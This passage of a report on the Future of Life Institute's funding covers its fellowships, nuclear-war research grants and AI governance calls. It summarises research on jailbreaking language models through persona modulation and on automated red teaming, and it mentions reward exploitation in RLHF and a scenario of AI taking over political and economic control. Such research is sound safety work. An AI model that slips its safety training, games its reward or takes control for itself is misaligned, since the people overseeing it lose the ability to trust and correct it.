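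Most of this spending does not appear in FLI's own accounts. Siviq's copy of the 2024 return lists no university grants for fellowships, though $125,000 for individuals in the US could include some stipends. The Beneficial AI Foundation paid Berkeley $440,300 over 2023 and 2024. Impala lists no purpose for the payment, but its size would be consistent with fellowship funding, since the three fellows there whom Open Philanthropy did not also fund (Jones, Pan and Yin) would have cost about $380,000 in that time. Lightcone's $1.9 million grant to the Beneficial AI Foundation probably dates from the same years, so some of Buterin's money seems to have passed through three charities before it reached a university or Good Ventures.

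MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also had fellows in 2024, but neither FLI nor the Beneficial AI Foundation lists these universities among its US recipients. Another organization probably paid for those fellowships, most likely the host of a donor-advised fund.

### What the fellows published

FLI lists 15 papers as results of the PhD fellowships. Casper, who studied at MIT, is the lead author of two and a co-author of a third. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) is about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Earlier automated methods needed a classifier that could already recognise bad outputs, but anyone with such a classifier can simply filter those outputs, so finding more of them adds little. Casper and his co-authors started without a classifier. They sampled the model's outputs, had people label them, trained a classifier on the labels, and then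 trained a second model to write prompts that led to outputs the classifier flagged. They tried this on GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, to find prompts that made it state falsehoods, and published 20,000 labelled statements from the work.

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), which Casper co-authored, showed how easily a model's safety training could fail. The researchers used one AI model to write prompts that steered another into playing a character who would agree to harmful requests. The method raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. Prompts written for GPT-4 also worked on models from other developers. These rates are for 2023 models, which developers have long since replaced.

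Three fellows (Casper, Chen and Anwar) co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) with many others. In this training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to score well on those predictions. The paper sorts the method's problems by stage: people misjudge answers they can't check, one scoring model can't represent people who disagree, and a model may learn to exploit errors in the scoring. It also separates problems that better engineering could solve from those that need a different method, and proposes what developers should disclose about their training. The paper is the best published sign that the fellowships may have created the community FLI wants, since three students at three universities worked on it together within about a year of their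 selection.

Jin's group studied cooperation between AI systems in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which several copies of a language model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each copy decides how much to take, the copies discuss the result, and the stock then regrows unless they have taken too much. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

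The list is a poor measure of what the fellowships produced. Eleven of the 15 papers come from the lab that Jin now runs, and 12 of the 17 PhD fellows have no paper on it. FLI reports "no results to show yet" for the postdoctoral fellows, four years after the first of them was due to start. Active machine learning researchers rarely go that long without publishing, so the website is most likely out of date.

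The fellowships may have contributed little to some of the listed papers. Jin presented one at NeurIPS 2022, for which submissions were due in May, before the first fellowships began. Yawen Duan co-wrote another, a 2023 survey of AI alignment, but FLI now lists him in the class of 2026. An earlier version of FLI's page listed him in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, so he may have deferred or started again elsewhere. Several papers from Jin's lab, including those on political bias and on content moderation in different countries, also look closer to the smaller harms that FLI normally excludes than to existential risk.

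### The US-China fellowship

In 2024 FLI launched the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* on the same financial terms. They fund research, mostly in political science, on reducing risk in relations between the two countries over AI. Applicants do not have to connect their work to an existential catastrophe.

FLI set out two lines of research. The first is whether global governance could keep the two countries from cutting corners on safety in a race to build advanced AI. FLI cites work on nuclear weapons that found that contact between scientists helped determine whether the US shared safety technology with its rivals. It also cites an argument that arms control is unlikely to achieve much, because military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI and neither side could check what the other had. The second is how much the two countries already cooperate, how their approaches to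 risk differ, and whether treaties, technical standards or informal agreements would suit them best. FLI also includes research on what other countries could do.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes one dissertation, presumably that of Kayla Blomquist, the programme's only fellow at Oxford. The dissertation compares how the US, China and other states seek status and legitimacy through AI. Such work could help explain why governments would race even when racing makes them less safe, but it would contribute only indirectly to designing an agreement.

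### The pledge and the pause

The technical fellowships now come with a condition on later employment. FLI asks fellows to acknowledge its view that joining a company is "a net negative for humanity" if the company is racing to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and it includes their safety teams. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept.

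The condition seems to be fairly new. *Welcome to Apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a post by fellows advertising an earlier round, quotes the eligibility rules at length and includes nothing like it. The US-China page does not have it either. FLI's stated aim is a research community without financial conflicts of interest, but the condition will deter some strong applicants because these companies are among the main employers of technical safety researchers.

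Most former fellows' later positions are undocumented. FLI says that fellows have joined "leading institutions", but the only later post it names is Jin's assistant professorship at the University of Toronto. It is still early for most of the others. The class of 2022 has five years of funding, until 2027, so many of those fellows could still be students.

In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its fellowships as "currently closed for new applications", and there will be no round this autumn. The last deadlines were 21 November 2025 for both PhD fellowships and 5 January 2026 for the postdoctoral one. FLI's only stated reason is that it wants "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future", and it has no date for a decision. Lack of money is unlikely to be the cause, because a new class of five costs around $300,000 a year. The pledge suggests that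 FLI was unhappy about where some safety researchers end up, which may have been one reason for the pause, but FLI has not said so. Nothing in the notice affects current fellows, and FLI committed in its 2022 annual report to funding the first class throughout their studies.

### How much difference the fellowships made

The papers show that some fellows did the kind of research FLI wanted, but not how much of it would have happened without FLI. A panel that picks one applicant in eleven will pick people who were likely to do well anyway, and a doctoral student in computer science can often get funding from an adviser's grants or from teaching.

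FLI's funding probably made the least difference for the five fellows whose costs it split with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also chosen these fellows and was paying the full cost of six others in the same class, so it might well have paid FLI's half too. In that case, FLI's money mainly let Open Philanthropy spend more on something else. The case that FLI's funding made a difference is stronger for students who were already in a PhD programme and whose existing funding did not let them work on AI existential safety. FLI asked these applicants to explain the problem, but their explanations were self-reported, and FLI has not published which fellows applied on this basis.

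The published praise comes from people with a stake in the programme. Chen and Jin, for example, strongly recommended it to applicants for the 2023 class while holding fellowships themselves.

A fairer test would compare fellows with short-listed applicants who narrowly missed out. FLI knows who they are, but nobody seems to have tracked what they did next. Even that test would be weak with so few people. Suppose 80% of the 17 technical PhD fellows still worked on AI safety some years later, against 60% of 17 who narrowly missed out. The margin of error on that gap would be about 30 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. FLI might learn more by asking each fellow's adviser what the student would otherwise have worked on, and who would have paid.

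## Research grants on the effects of nuclear war

A year after opening the fellowships, FLI offered at least $3 million for research on what a nuclear war would do to people, the climate and the food supply. In May 2023 it published ten awards, which are among the few grants since the 2021 gift that are unrelated to AI. Most of them concern whether burning cities would put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to cause a worldwide famine, a question that has divided researchers since the 1980s.

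### Why FLI took up nuclear war in 2022

In the call for proposals on its *Nuclear War Research* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave "recent threats to use nuclear weapons" as a reason for the programme. FLI named no country, but it was almost certainly referring to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February and put its nuclear forces on higher alert within days.

On 6 August 2022, FLI gave its Future of Life Award to eight pioneers of nuclear winter research, including Alan Robock, with $50,000 each, according to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Distinguished Professor Alan Robock Receives the 2022 Future of Life Award*. Five weeks later, Robock forwarded the call for research proposals to a mailing list for geoengineering researchers. In *The Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear War, An International Request for Research Proposals*, Robock (2022) pointed out that some of the call's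 topics were close to their own work on particles in the stratosphere.

FLI's aim was partly political. Akhil (2022), in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter*, wrote that the world needed "new science and advocacy that can compel policymakers" to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. Akhil also credited the award winners with convincing Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race, though its end had many other causes.

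Few private funders were paying for this research. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million in March 2017 and another $3 million in April 2020, both for work by Robock and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado. The second grant, which covered three years, was due to end in the spring of 2023, just as FLI was choosing its grantees. FLI's $3 million was about half of what Open Philanthropy had given over six years.

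### How burning cities could cause a famine

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across a wide area. Where there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, and its rising air carries soot towards the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it doesn't rain in the stratosphere. Sunlight also warms the black particles there, so they rise further. The soot can then spread around the world and dim the sunlight for years. During this nuclear winter, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests shrink in countries far from the war.

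In climate models, a limited war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere cools the planet by 1.8 °C and reduces precipitation by 8% for at least five years. Six crop models gave similar estimates for maize, with production falling by about 13% over those years. Their estimates varied much more for wheat (11%, give or take 8 points) and rice (3%, give or take 5), so rice production might not fall at all.

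Robock's group had gone on to estimate deaths by combining a climate model, a crop model and a fishery model. It ran six scenarios with different amounts of soot and calculated how much food each country would have once its stores ran out. According to the abstract for the Future of Life Institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* (2023), more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the US and Russia.

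### The call and the awards

FLI asked for research on the consequences of nuclear war, not on ways to mitigate them. Its list of topics included likely targets, urban fires, fallout, mass migration, the collapse of banking, psychological harm, and whether military doctrine takes account of the humanitarian evidence. All ten awards went to physical or biological modelling or to software for building war scenarios, and none went mainly to social research or military doctrine.

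FLI selected projects in two stages. Researchers sent a short letter of intent by 15 November 2022, and a panel chosen by FLI decided who could submit a full proposal, due in February. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them and could adjust their budgets. Reviewers had to judge expected scientific impact per dollar. FLI also limited overhead, the share a university takes for its general costs, to 15% of a project's direct costs, so at least $435,000 of a $500,000 grant had to pay for the research itself.

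A dash in the table marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Lead researcher and institution | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Robock, Rutgers University | Food supply after a nuclear war | $500,000 |
| Christoph Müller, Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (Germany) | Crop losses from cold, wet soil and floods | $500,000 |
| Christian Folberth, International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (Austria) | Many crop models run on the same scenarios | $462,024 |
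| Francesco Pausata, University of Quebec in Montreal (Canada) | Smoke composition and its effect on climate | $450,000 |
| Susan Solomon, MIT | Ozone loss caused by chemicals in smoke | $283,857 |
| James Haywood, University of Exeter (UK) | Climate effects of three different wars | $272,000 |
| Alex Wellerstein, Stevens Institute of Technology | Software for nuclear war scenarios | $144,992 |
| Owen Brian Toon, University of Colorado Boulder | Targets, casualties and smoke | – |
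| Nicole Lovenduski, University of Colorado Boulder | Damage to plants and plankton from ultraviolet light | – |
| – | Urban fires and the height of their smoke | – |

The seven confirmed amounts add up to $2,612,873. FLI expected typical awards of $100,000 to $500,000, and three more in that range would bring the total to between $2.9 million and $4.1 million. FLI had promised $3 million, so the real total is probably above the low end of that estimate. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* gives no exact figure, only a commitment of "millions of dollars" over three years.

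The seven grants averaged about $373,000, much more than the $149,000 average for project grants in the 2015 round. This time FLI paid enough for a postdoctoral researcher or a couple of students.

### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

Every forecast of a nuclear famine starts from an amount of soot. Researchers estimate this amount by multiplying five quantities: the area that burns, the fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot from each kilogram of burned fuel, and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere before rain removes it. Errors in these quantities also multiply, so if three of them were each double their true values, the soot estimate would be eight times too high.

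The share of soot that reaches the stratosphere is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how hot the fire is and on the weather above it. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an urban fire in detail and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to change the global climate. Robock and Toon objected that the team had chosen an area with too little fuel for a firestorm. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main US weapons laboratory, also studied the problem. The publications in its *Modeling Nuclear Cloud Rise and Fallout in Complex Environments* include a 2020 paper by Benjamin Wagman on whether urban fires could disturb the global climate.

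The project that addresses this most directly is the Future of Life Institute's *WUDAPT-based framework for numerical simulations of nuclear urban fires and pyroconvective plumes*. WUDAPT is a method for describing the form of cities worldwide. The researchers planned to use these descriptions in a model in which fire and weather affect each other, and to calculate how much heat and smoke a burning city would produce and how high the smoke would rise. If this works, they could compare cities with very different amounts of fuel, which is what Robock and the Los Alamos team disagreed about. The model would still need checking against real fires, but large urban firestorms are rare.

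Pausata's project is about what the smoke contains. According to the abstract for the Future of Life Institute's *Constraining Nuclear War Fire Emissions and their Impacts on the Climate System* (2023), earlier studies simulated only soot and added it all to the atmosphere within a day or a single model step. Real smoke also contains organic particles, which can outweigh the soot by more than ten to one in forest fires. It isn't obvious whether these particles would strengthen or weaken the climate effect, because an organic coating may make smoke absorb more sunlight but also shorten the time it stays in the air, according to FLI's call.

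The Future of Life Institute's *Studies of Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Conflicts* (2023) describes Toon's plan to complete a database of how much soot different materials give off and a list of military targets in NATO countries, Russia and Russia's allies, and then to compare attacks on military targets with attacks on cities. The comparison matters because many missile silos and bases are far from any city, so a war aimed mainly at them might burn much less fuel. Wellerstein's software (the Future of Life Institute's *TARGETMAP* (2023)) would let other researchers change the targets and weapons in a scenario and see the effects of each choice.

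Haywood's group would check whether earlier climate results hold up in a more detailed model. The Future of Life Institute's *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)* (2023) describes runs of a British climate model, UKESM1, for an all-out war between the US and Russia, a war between India and Pakistan, and a smaller conflict in eastern Europe with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized weapons. The group would vary the season and the height of the smoke and follow each case for twenty years. Of all the projects' scenarios, the eastern European one is closest to the war that prompted the programme.

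### Food and ozone

The three crop projects received $1.46 million, more than half of the confirmed money. They take the amount of soot as given, so they can't settle the dispute over it, but they are useful whichever side is right. Folberth's group planned to run its models at several levels of soot, so a reader who trusts the lower estimates could look up the harvest projected for those levels.

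Müller's project aims to correct a fault in the crop models. Researchers built them to study global warming, and they handle heat and drought much better than frost or waterlogged fields. The Future of Life Institute's *Improving the representation of crop production losses due to nuclear conflict (CODEC)* (2023) therefore calls existing forecasts "overly optimistic". Folberth's project, the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war* (2023), includes changes that could raise or lower the estimates. Farmers might switch crops or planting dates, but they might also run short of fertilizer and workers. Robock's group also planned to examine trade and the sharing of food within countries. These could matter as much as the harvest, since people can starve in a country that has enough food on average.

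Solomon and Lovenduski study a separate danger, that smoke and heat could destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Future of Life Institute's *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war* (2023) adds the chlorine and bromine released by burning plastics, flame retardants and insulation, which earlier estimates left out. Lovenduski would then model how the extra ultraviolet light affects crops, wild plants and phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of most marine food chains.

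Some of these researchers expected grim results before they started. Müller promised evidence of "catastrophic" effects in the project's abstract, and Solomon's group thought its chemistry was "highly likely" to increase the forecast ozone loss. FLI was not neutral either. It gave grants to Robock and Toon nine months after giving them a prize, and none of the nine grants with a confirmed recipient went to Los Alamos or Livermore. Outside review limits how far FLI's sympathies could affect the choice of projects, but FLI wrote the list of topics and picked the panel that screened the first letters. At least three of the projects could still support the sceptics, because a better model of fires, smoke or targets may well predict less soot.

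### First results and the official reviews

FLI's programme page has the abstracts of the ten proposals but no list of resulting papers. One published study, *Sunburned plankton* (2025), closely matches a grant. In it, Coupe, Lovenduski and colleagues used laboratory and field measurements to work out how ultraviolet light slows photosynthesis in phytoplankton, and built the effect into CESM2, a widely used American climate model. Their version also calculates how deep three kinds of ultraviolet light penetrate the sea, including UV-C, which hardly ever reaches the ground today because the atmosphere absorbs it.

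The paper covers most of the marine half of Lovenduski's proposal to FLI, so FLI very likely funded some of the work. It may not have funded all of it, because the paper is also about the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and several of the co-authors study that period. The paper is mainly about building a model, and further simulations are needed to answer the grant's larger question of what a nuclear war would do to food webs on land and at sea.

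Other results may take a while. FLI wanted projects to start around September 2023, but Müller's began in February 2024 and runs until 31 December 2026, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *CODEC*.

That timing made it hard for the programme to influence the main official review so far, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee assessed existing research and named the main uncertainties at each step from explosion to fire, smoke and climate. It did no modelling of its own and did not say which kinds of war would lead to which outcomes. The review came out in June 2025, five months before the plankton paper, so it could not have cited the published version. Whether it cites other work from the programme is unconfirmed. The programme may have a better chance of influencing the United Nations panel on the effects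 of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

### Payment abroad and the question of a second round

FLI originally planned to pay all the grants through its donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but it sent at least some of the money, $619,861 in 2024, through CAF America.

Four of the confirmed awards, worth $1.68 million, went to institutions outside the US. A US charity that gives money abroad must make sure the recipient uses it for charitable purposes, which means checking institutions that operate under foreign law. CAF America does this for donors, so FLI's return lists CAF America instead of Potsdam or Exeter. The $619,861 is 37% of the four foreign awards, slightly more than one year's share of a three-year grant, so it was probably a single instalment.

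FLI called its 2022 competition its "first" on the subject, but it has not announced a second and now lists the programme among those that are closed or completed. The call allowed for renewals if grantees reported satisfactory progress, and three-year projects that began on time would have ended only this autumn. FLI's later funding for nuclear risk has been tied to AI. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes one such grant, to the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers who model the effects of nuclear war can also apply to other funders. A group that includes the Carnegie Corporation of New York and Longview Philanthropy has awarded $491,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison for such work.

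## Calls for proposals on power concentration and AI governance

Since the nuclear war competition, FLI has run five themed calls for proposals, all about AI. They closed between April 2024 and February 2026 and led to 59 grants. The smallest grants were $15,000, and the largest confirmed grant was $1.66 million. The table leaves out an AI hardware round that FLI ran with another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

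| Call | Deadline | Budget, or total awarded | Expected size of each grant | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the UN development goals | April 2024 | $150,000 awarded | $15,000 | 10 |
| Designs for global AI institutions | April 2024 | $90,000 awarded | $15,000 | 6 |
| Power concentration | October 2024 | up to $4 million | $100,000–500,000 | 13 |
| Multistakeholder engagement | February 2025 | up to $5 million | $100,000–500,000 | 14 |
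| Religious projects | February 2026 | up to $1.5 million | $30,000–300,000 | 16 |

### Why FLI worried about concentrated power

In mid-2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered up to $4 million for work to counter AI-driven concentration of power. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the page giving FLI's reasons, defines power broadly. It can mean owning or exploiting a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, controlling what people see and hear, or holding political authority. Powerful groups in the past usually had some mix of these, and FLI fears that AI could let one group take nearly all of them and keep them permanently.

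FLI described three ways this could happen. A government could use AI to watch its citizens and manipulate online debate until democracy collapsed. A few companies could become more powerful than elected governments, while most people lost their economic value and political influence. Or an AI system able to run much of politics and the economy for someone could run them for itself, leaving no human in charge. The last scenario reflects FLI's older worry about uncontrollable AI more than a concern about power in few hands, and it explains why FLI ruled out projects likely to transfer power to AI systems, even decentralised ones.

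FLI said AI was "on course" to concentrate power, but gave no figures on market shares or training costs and did not discuss whether competition between developers might keep power spread out. That may be reasonable for a call for proposals. FLI later said its first goal had been to find out who was working on the problem and how.

FLI's most specific argument was against the expectation that open-source AI models, which anyone can copy and change, will spread power widely by themselves. It said that today's largest technology companies grew very powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives, and that the benefits of open projects often go to whoever has the most resources. (Someone who downloads a large model for free still needs expensive chips to run it for millions of users.) FLI thought open source might make some companies less dependent on others but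 would not do much for the general public. It still invited studies of when open source had reduced the concentration of power and when it had increased it.

### What FLI would and wouldn't fund

FLI's other suggested topics included "public AI", which would be built outside the usual corporate model and be more directly accountable to the public, and AI assistants that are loyal to their users. It also wanted work on legal remedies for abuses of power, ways to share income if human labour loses its value, and new methods for learning what the public wants.

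The list of unpromising proposals shows FLI's own position more clearly. FLI did not want projects that dismissed the rapid growth of AI or the need for safety, only called for stronger use of existing antitrust tools, or equated "democratization" with making AI widely available. Competition campaigners who think talk of AGI is hype and open-source developers who see wide release as the remedy would have struggled under these rules, though both groups have long been interested in the subject.

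Academics and nonprofit organisations could apply for projects of up to three years. As in the nuclear war competition, outside experts would review the proposals in confidence. FLI planned two rounds of review, the first beginning on 30 July 2024. FLI's newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* gives 15 September as the date for the second, but the programme's page gives 31 October, so FLI probably extended the deadline. It has not explained the change or said how many people applied.

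### The 13 awards

FLI describes nine of the 13 projects on the programme's page. Two of the nine are journalism projects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that runs the Doomsday Clock, planned articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, and its technology desk The Markup planned investigations into who controls AI development. They also planned to extend CalMatters' Digital Democracy tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. FLI has a stake in these stories because it also lobbies on AI laws, usually for stricter ones than the companies want.

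Four projects are mainly research. In one, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and the Institute for Law & AI would work out when and how agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission should take into account claims that a merger of two AI companies would help the US stay ahead of China. Regulators trying to block a merger could face such claims quite soon, and FLI considers the existing guidance inadequate.

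Another team would build an index of how far AI helps governments concentrate power, covering mature democracies as well as authoritarian states. A related project would review laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance to find where existing checks are weakest, drawing on research into terrorism and emergency powers. The fourth project, by Formation Research, is about "lock-in", where a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time. The group planned to estimate how likely different kinds of lock-in are and to build a benchmark for the risk that an AI system adds. These forecasts will be hard to test because nobody has seen a lock-in caused by AI, so the researchers can check their model only against loose historical parallels, such as long-lived dictatorships.

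The remaining three are technical. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, is working on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with a little more training. CAIS wants safeguards that survive this, so that a developer could release a model widely with less risk of misuse. CAIS would spend the grant on its own call for proposals, so other researchers would do most of the work and FLI would not choose them.

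Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, planned to simulate social media discussions before an election and use them to test defences against AI-powered manipulation. A simulation avoids the ethical problem of running such tests on real voters, but its results are useful only to the extent that the simulated people react like real ones.

OpenMined, a nonprofit led by Andrew Trask, received the largest confirmed award. AI companies build their models from millions of sources, and many publishers have sued or blocked access because they have no practical way to control their material and charge for it. OpenMined would build a prototype in which each publisher keeps its data on its own machines. An AI company would send a query, and the publisher's machine would compute the answer. The publisher would be paid for each query and could refuse uses it dislikes. The prototype could show that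 this works technically, but AI companies may not be willing to pay for data on these terms, particularly if courts let them use it for free.

Most of the nine projects study, measure or report on power concentration. The main exception is OpenMined, which is trying to build an alternative to the way AI companies now operate. FLI had invited proposals on public AI, loyal assistants and sharing income, but none of the projects is mainly about any of these.

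### What the awards cost

An unofficial tally puts the 13 awards at about $5.6 million, which would be 40% over FLI's stated maximum. FLI's own 2025 records confirm three of the amounts, totaling $2.25 million: $1,661,750 for the OpenMined Foundation, $350,000 for CalMatters and $242,981 for the Institute for Security and Technology.

The $5.6 million tally is plausible, since it requires the other ten awards to average about $335,000, which is well within the range FLI expected. FLI quite likely went over $4 million, which would only require those ten to average more than about $175,000. The main reason is OpenMined's award, which is more than three times the $500,000 that FLI gave as the top of its range. FLI has not explained the exception, though its call said that the total would depend on the quality of the applications.

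FLI lists no publications on the programme's page, but the projects may still have produced some, because newsrooms and think tanks publish on their own sites. The three award records also date from 8 July 2025, so a three-year project could run until 2028.

### The small grants of 2024

Earlier in 2024, FLI ran two smaller calls at the same time, one on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and one on global institutions for governing AI. They drew 130 entrants from 39 countries, 16 of whom received $15,000 each (Future of Life Institute, 2024). That was about one in eight, the same rate as in 2015.

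FLI wanted detailed studies of how AI had affected four of the development goals that UN members set for 2030 (poverty, health, energy and climate) and how it would probably affect them in the near future, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants for nonprofits. Researchers could look at AI built for one of these goals or at AI that had affected a goal by accident.

This question matters to FLI's wider case against the race to AGI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said when announcing the grants that AI's benefits in health, education and clean energy "could largely already be realized" with systems built for specific problems. If so, the world would lose little by going without AGI. Careful studies of what such systems have achieved could support or undermine her claim.

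Seven of the ten recipients worked outside Europe, with two in India, four in Africa and one in Colombia. Four projects were about health, including two on deaths or care in pregnancy and childbirth in South Africa and Kenya. Three were about poverty and three about climate, and none was mainly about energy. In the US, $15,000 pays for perhaps two or three months of a researcher's time, though it goes further in Ethiopia or Kenya. It is enough for a paper that reviews existing evidence, but hardly for a large field study. It is unconfirmed whether all ten papers were published.

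### Designs for global institutions

In its call on institutions, FLI asked how the world could remain stable with no AGI projects, one, or several. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, a stricter definition than most. Granted AI's *Future of Life Institute Call for Designs for Global Institutions Governing AI* reproduces the call's reasoning, much of which came from Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director.

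Having no AGI projects would require enforcement to make sure that nobody cheats. A single project would raise a problem of trust, because even an AGI that obeyed its operator perfectly would give that operator far too much power. Rival governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and might try to destroy it. FLI therefore thought that the great powers would have to build a single AGI together, or hand it to a new global institution as soon as it was built. If there were several projects, countries would have to maintain a delicate balance of power.

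The six winning designs covered all three cases:

- **José Villalobos Ruiz** (Institute for Law & AI) proposed a treaty banning AGI that is misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what people want. He would begin with existing bans and limits on dangerous technologies and look for the places where they would fail for AGI.
- **Joel Christoph** (European University Institute) proposed a UN organisation that would enforce a moratorium on AGI and then run a single international project, possibly absorbing OpenAI and DeepMind.
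- **Haydn Belfield** (University of Cambridge) proposed two bodies that support each other. An inspection agency would let countries import large numbers of AI chips only if they accepted checks on how they used them. A "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, would carry out the largest training runs in one place.
- **Justin Bullock** (University of Washington) proposed a partnership between governments and leading companies, led by the US, the EU and China.
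- **Joshua Tan** (Metagov and the University of Oxford) proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories that would build several safe AGIs.
- **Katharina Zuegel** (Forum on Information and Democracy) proposed a certificate for ethically produced AI, modelled on Fair Trade.

Christoph's and Belfield's designs are hard to reconcile with the power-concentration call that FLI opened a few months later. An organisation that owns the world's only AGI project would hold more power than any company does today. FLI saw the difficulty and asked applicants how such a body could be kept accountable and free from capture by special interests. But the two calls still have opposite starting points, because limiting dangerous AI tends to favour a few closely watched projects, while spreading power favours many. FLI later tried to combine the two aims by requesting work on "safe decentralization".

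FLI lists four papers as a selection of the results. Christoph and Bullock each wrote about the institution they had proposed. The titles of the other two papers suggest a move towards more modest plans. Villalobos Ruiz, with Matthijs Maas, wrote about a framework convention, a kind of treaty in which countries agree on general aims and leave the details for later. Belfield's title includes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in place of the CERN for AI, so part of his global plan seems to have become a plan for one group of countries. If so, this is a useful result for $15,000, because FLI had wanted to know whether global institutions were realistic.

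### From papers to organised groups

FLI's next call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million for projects to "educate and engage" particular groups, such as trade unions or churches, or to organise the general public. Letters of intent were due on 4 February 2025 and full proposals in March, and FLI planned to decide in June.

According to FLI, polls showed that the public was worried about AI, but many lawmakers who understood the risks weren't convinced that their own voters shared the worry, and technology companies were lobbying them heavily. FLI reasoned that organised groups could make the public's concern visible, and that lawmakers would then feel enough pressure to act.

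The second step is the weak one, because lawmakers might know that people are worried about AI and still do little, since few voters choose a candidate on that basis. FLI offered no evidence for its explanation. If lawmakers underestimate the concern, a good survey or a visible protest by a grantee could be enough, but if voters care more about other things, the grantee has to change voters' priorities first, which takes longer.

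FLI strongly preferred proposals that used professional organisers and drew on earlier campaigns. Its examples of suitable projects included large protests about "imminent AI threats and lawmaker inaction" and social media campaigns reaching millions of people. Applicants had to explain their choice of group and tactic and set measurable goals. FLI was unlikely to fund anything too partisan or to cover an organisation's general costs, which it had allowed in the power-concentration call.

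The 14 funded projects vary widely. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* names several of the recipients. Three projects involve workers. One works with labour unions using Talk to the City, software that summarises the views of large numbers of people. Blueprint for Free Speech, an organisation that defends whistleblowers, would mobilise unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. A third would train students and workers whose fields AI is disrupting to build local networks. Other grants went to projects for parents, young people, Buddhists and clergy, and to the National Association of Voice Actors for a summit on AI and creative work.

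Several projects are closer to campaigning. The Economic Security Project, a US advocacy group, would challenge the dominance of large technology companies in Sacramento, California's capital, through "strategic policy fights" and coalitions. Another grantee is building a hub for holding AI companies to account. A third wants to prevent superintelligence and make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. A group called INHR runs a dialogue on military AI between the US, China and the EU, which is closer to diplomacy than to campaigning.

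The only confirmed amount is $200,000 for PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) record of the grant, *PauseAI US* (2026), has the same description as one of the 14 awards. FLI published the record in May 2026, almost a year after it had planned to make its decisions, so it may still publish the other amounts. If FLI kept to its budget, the 14 grants averaged at most $357,000.

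Some of the money went to groups that FLI already knew. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records an earlier grant of $500,000 to the makers of Talk to the City. IST appears in both this call and the one on power concentration. The calls were therefore not purely a way to find new people, though an existing relationship isn't a sign of favouritism, particularly with outside reviewers.

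At least two projects have visible activity. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and AI and Faith, a group that brings religious views into debates about AI, started an initiative to give pastors, imams and religious teachers practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks, according to IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). Blueprint for Free Speech has a page on what appears to be its funded project, where it explains that employees who report problems with AI at work need legal protection and that unions have helped win it before. Neither source has evidence that these projects led to the changes by lawmakers or employers that FLI ultimately wanted.

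### Religious projects

FLI's most recent call was open only to religious groups. It had already funded some faith and family organisations without a call. *Traditional Religions on AI Futures*, published by FLI, gives its reasons for this funding: religions have long experience of organising communities and of questions about purpose and personhood, yet the people who make the big decisions about AI hardly consult them. FLI called the beliefs behind those decisions "extremely unrepresentative".

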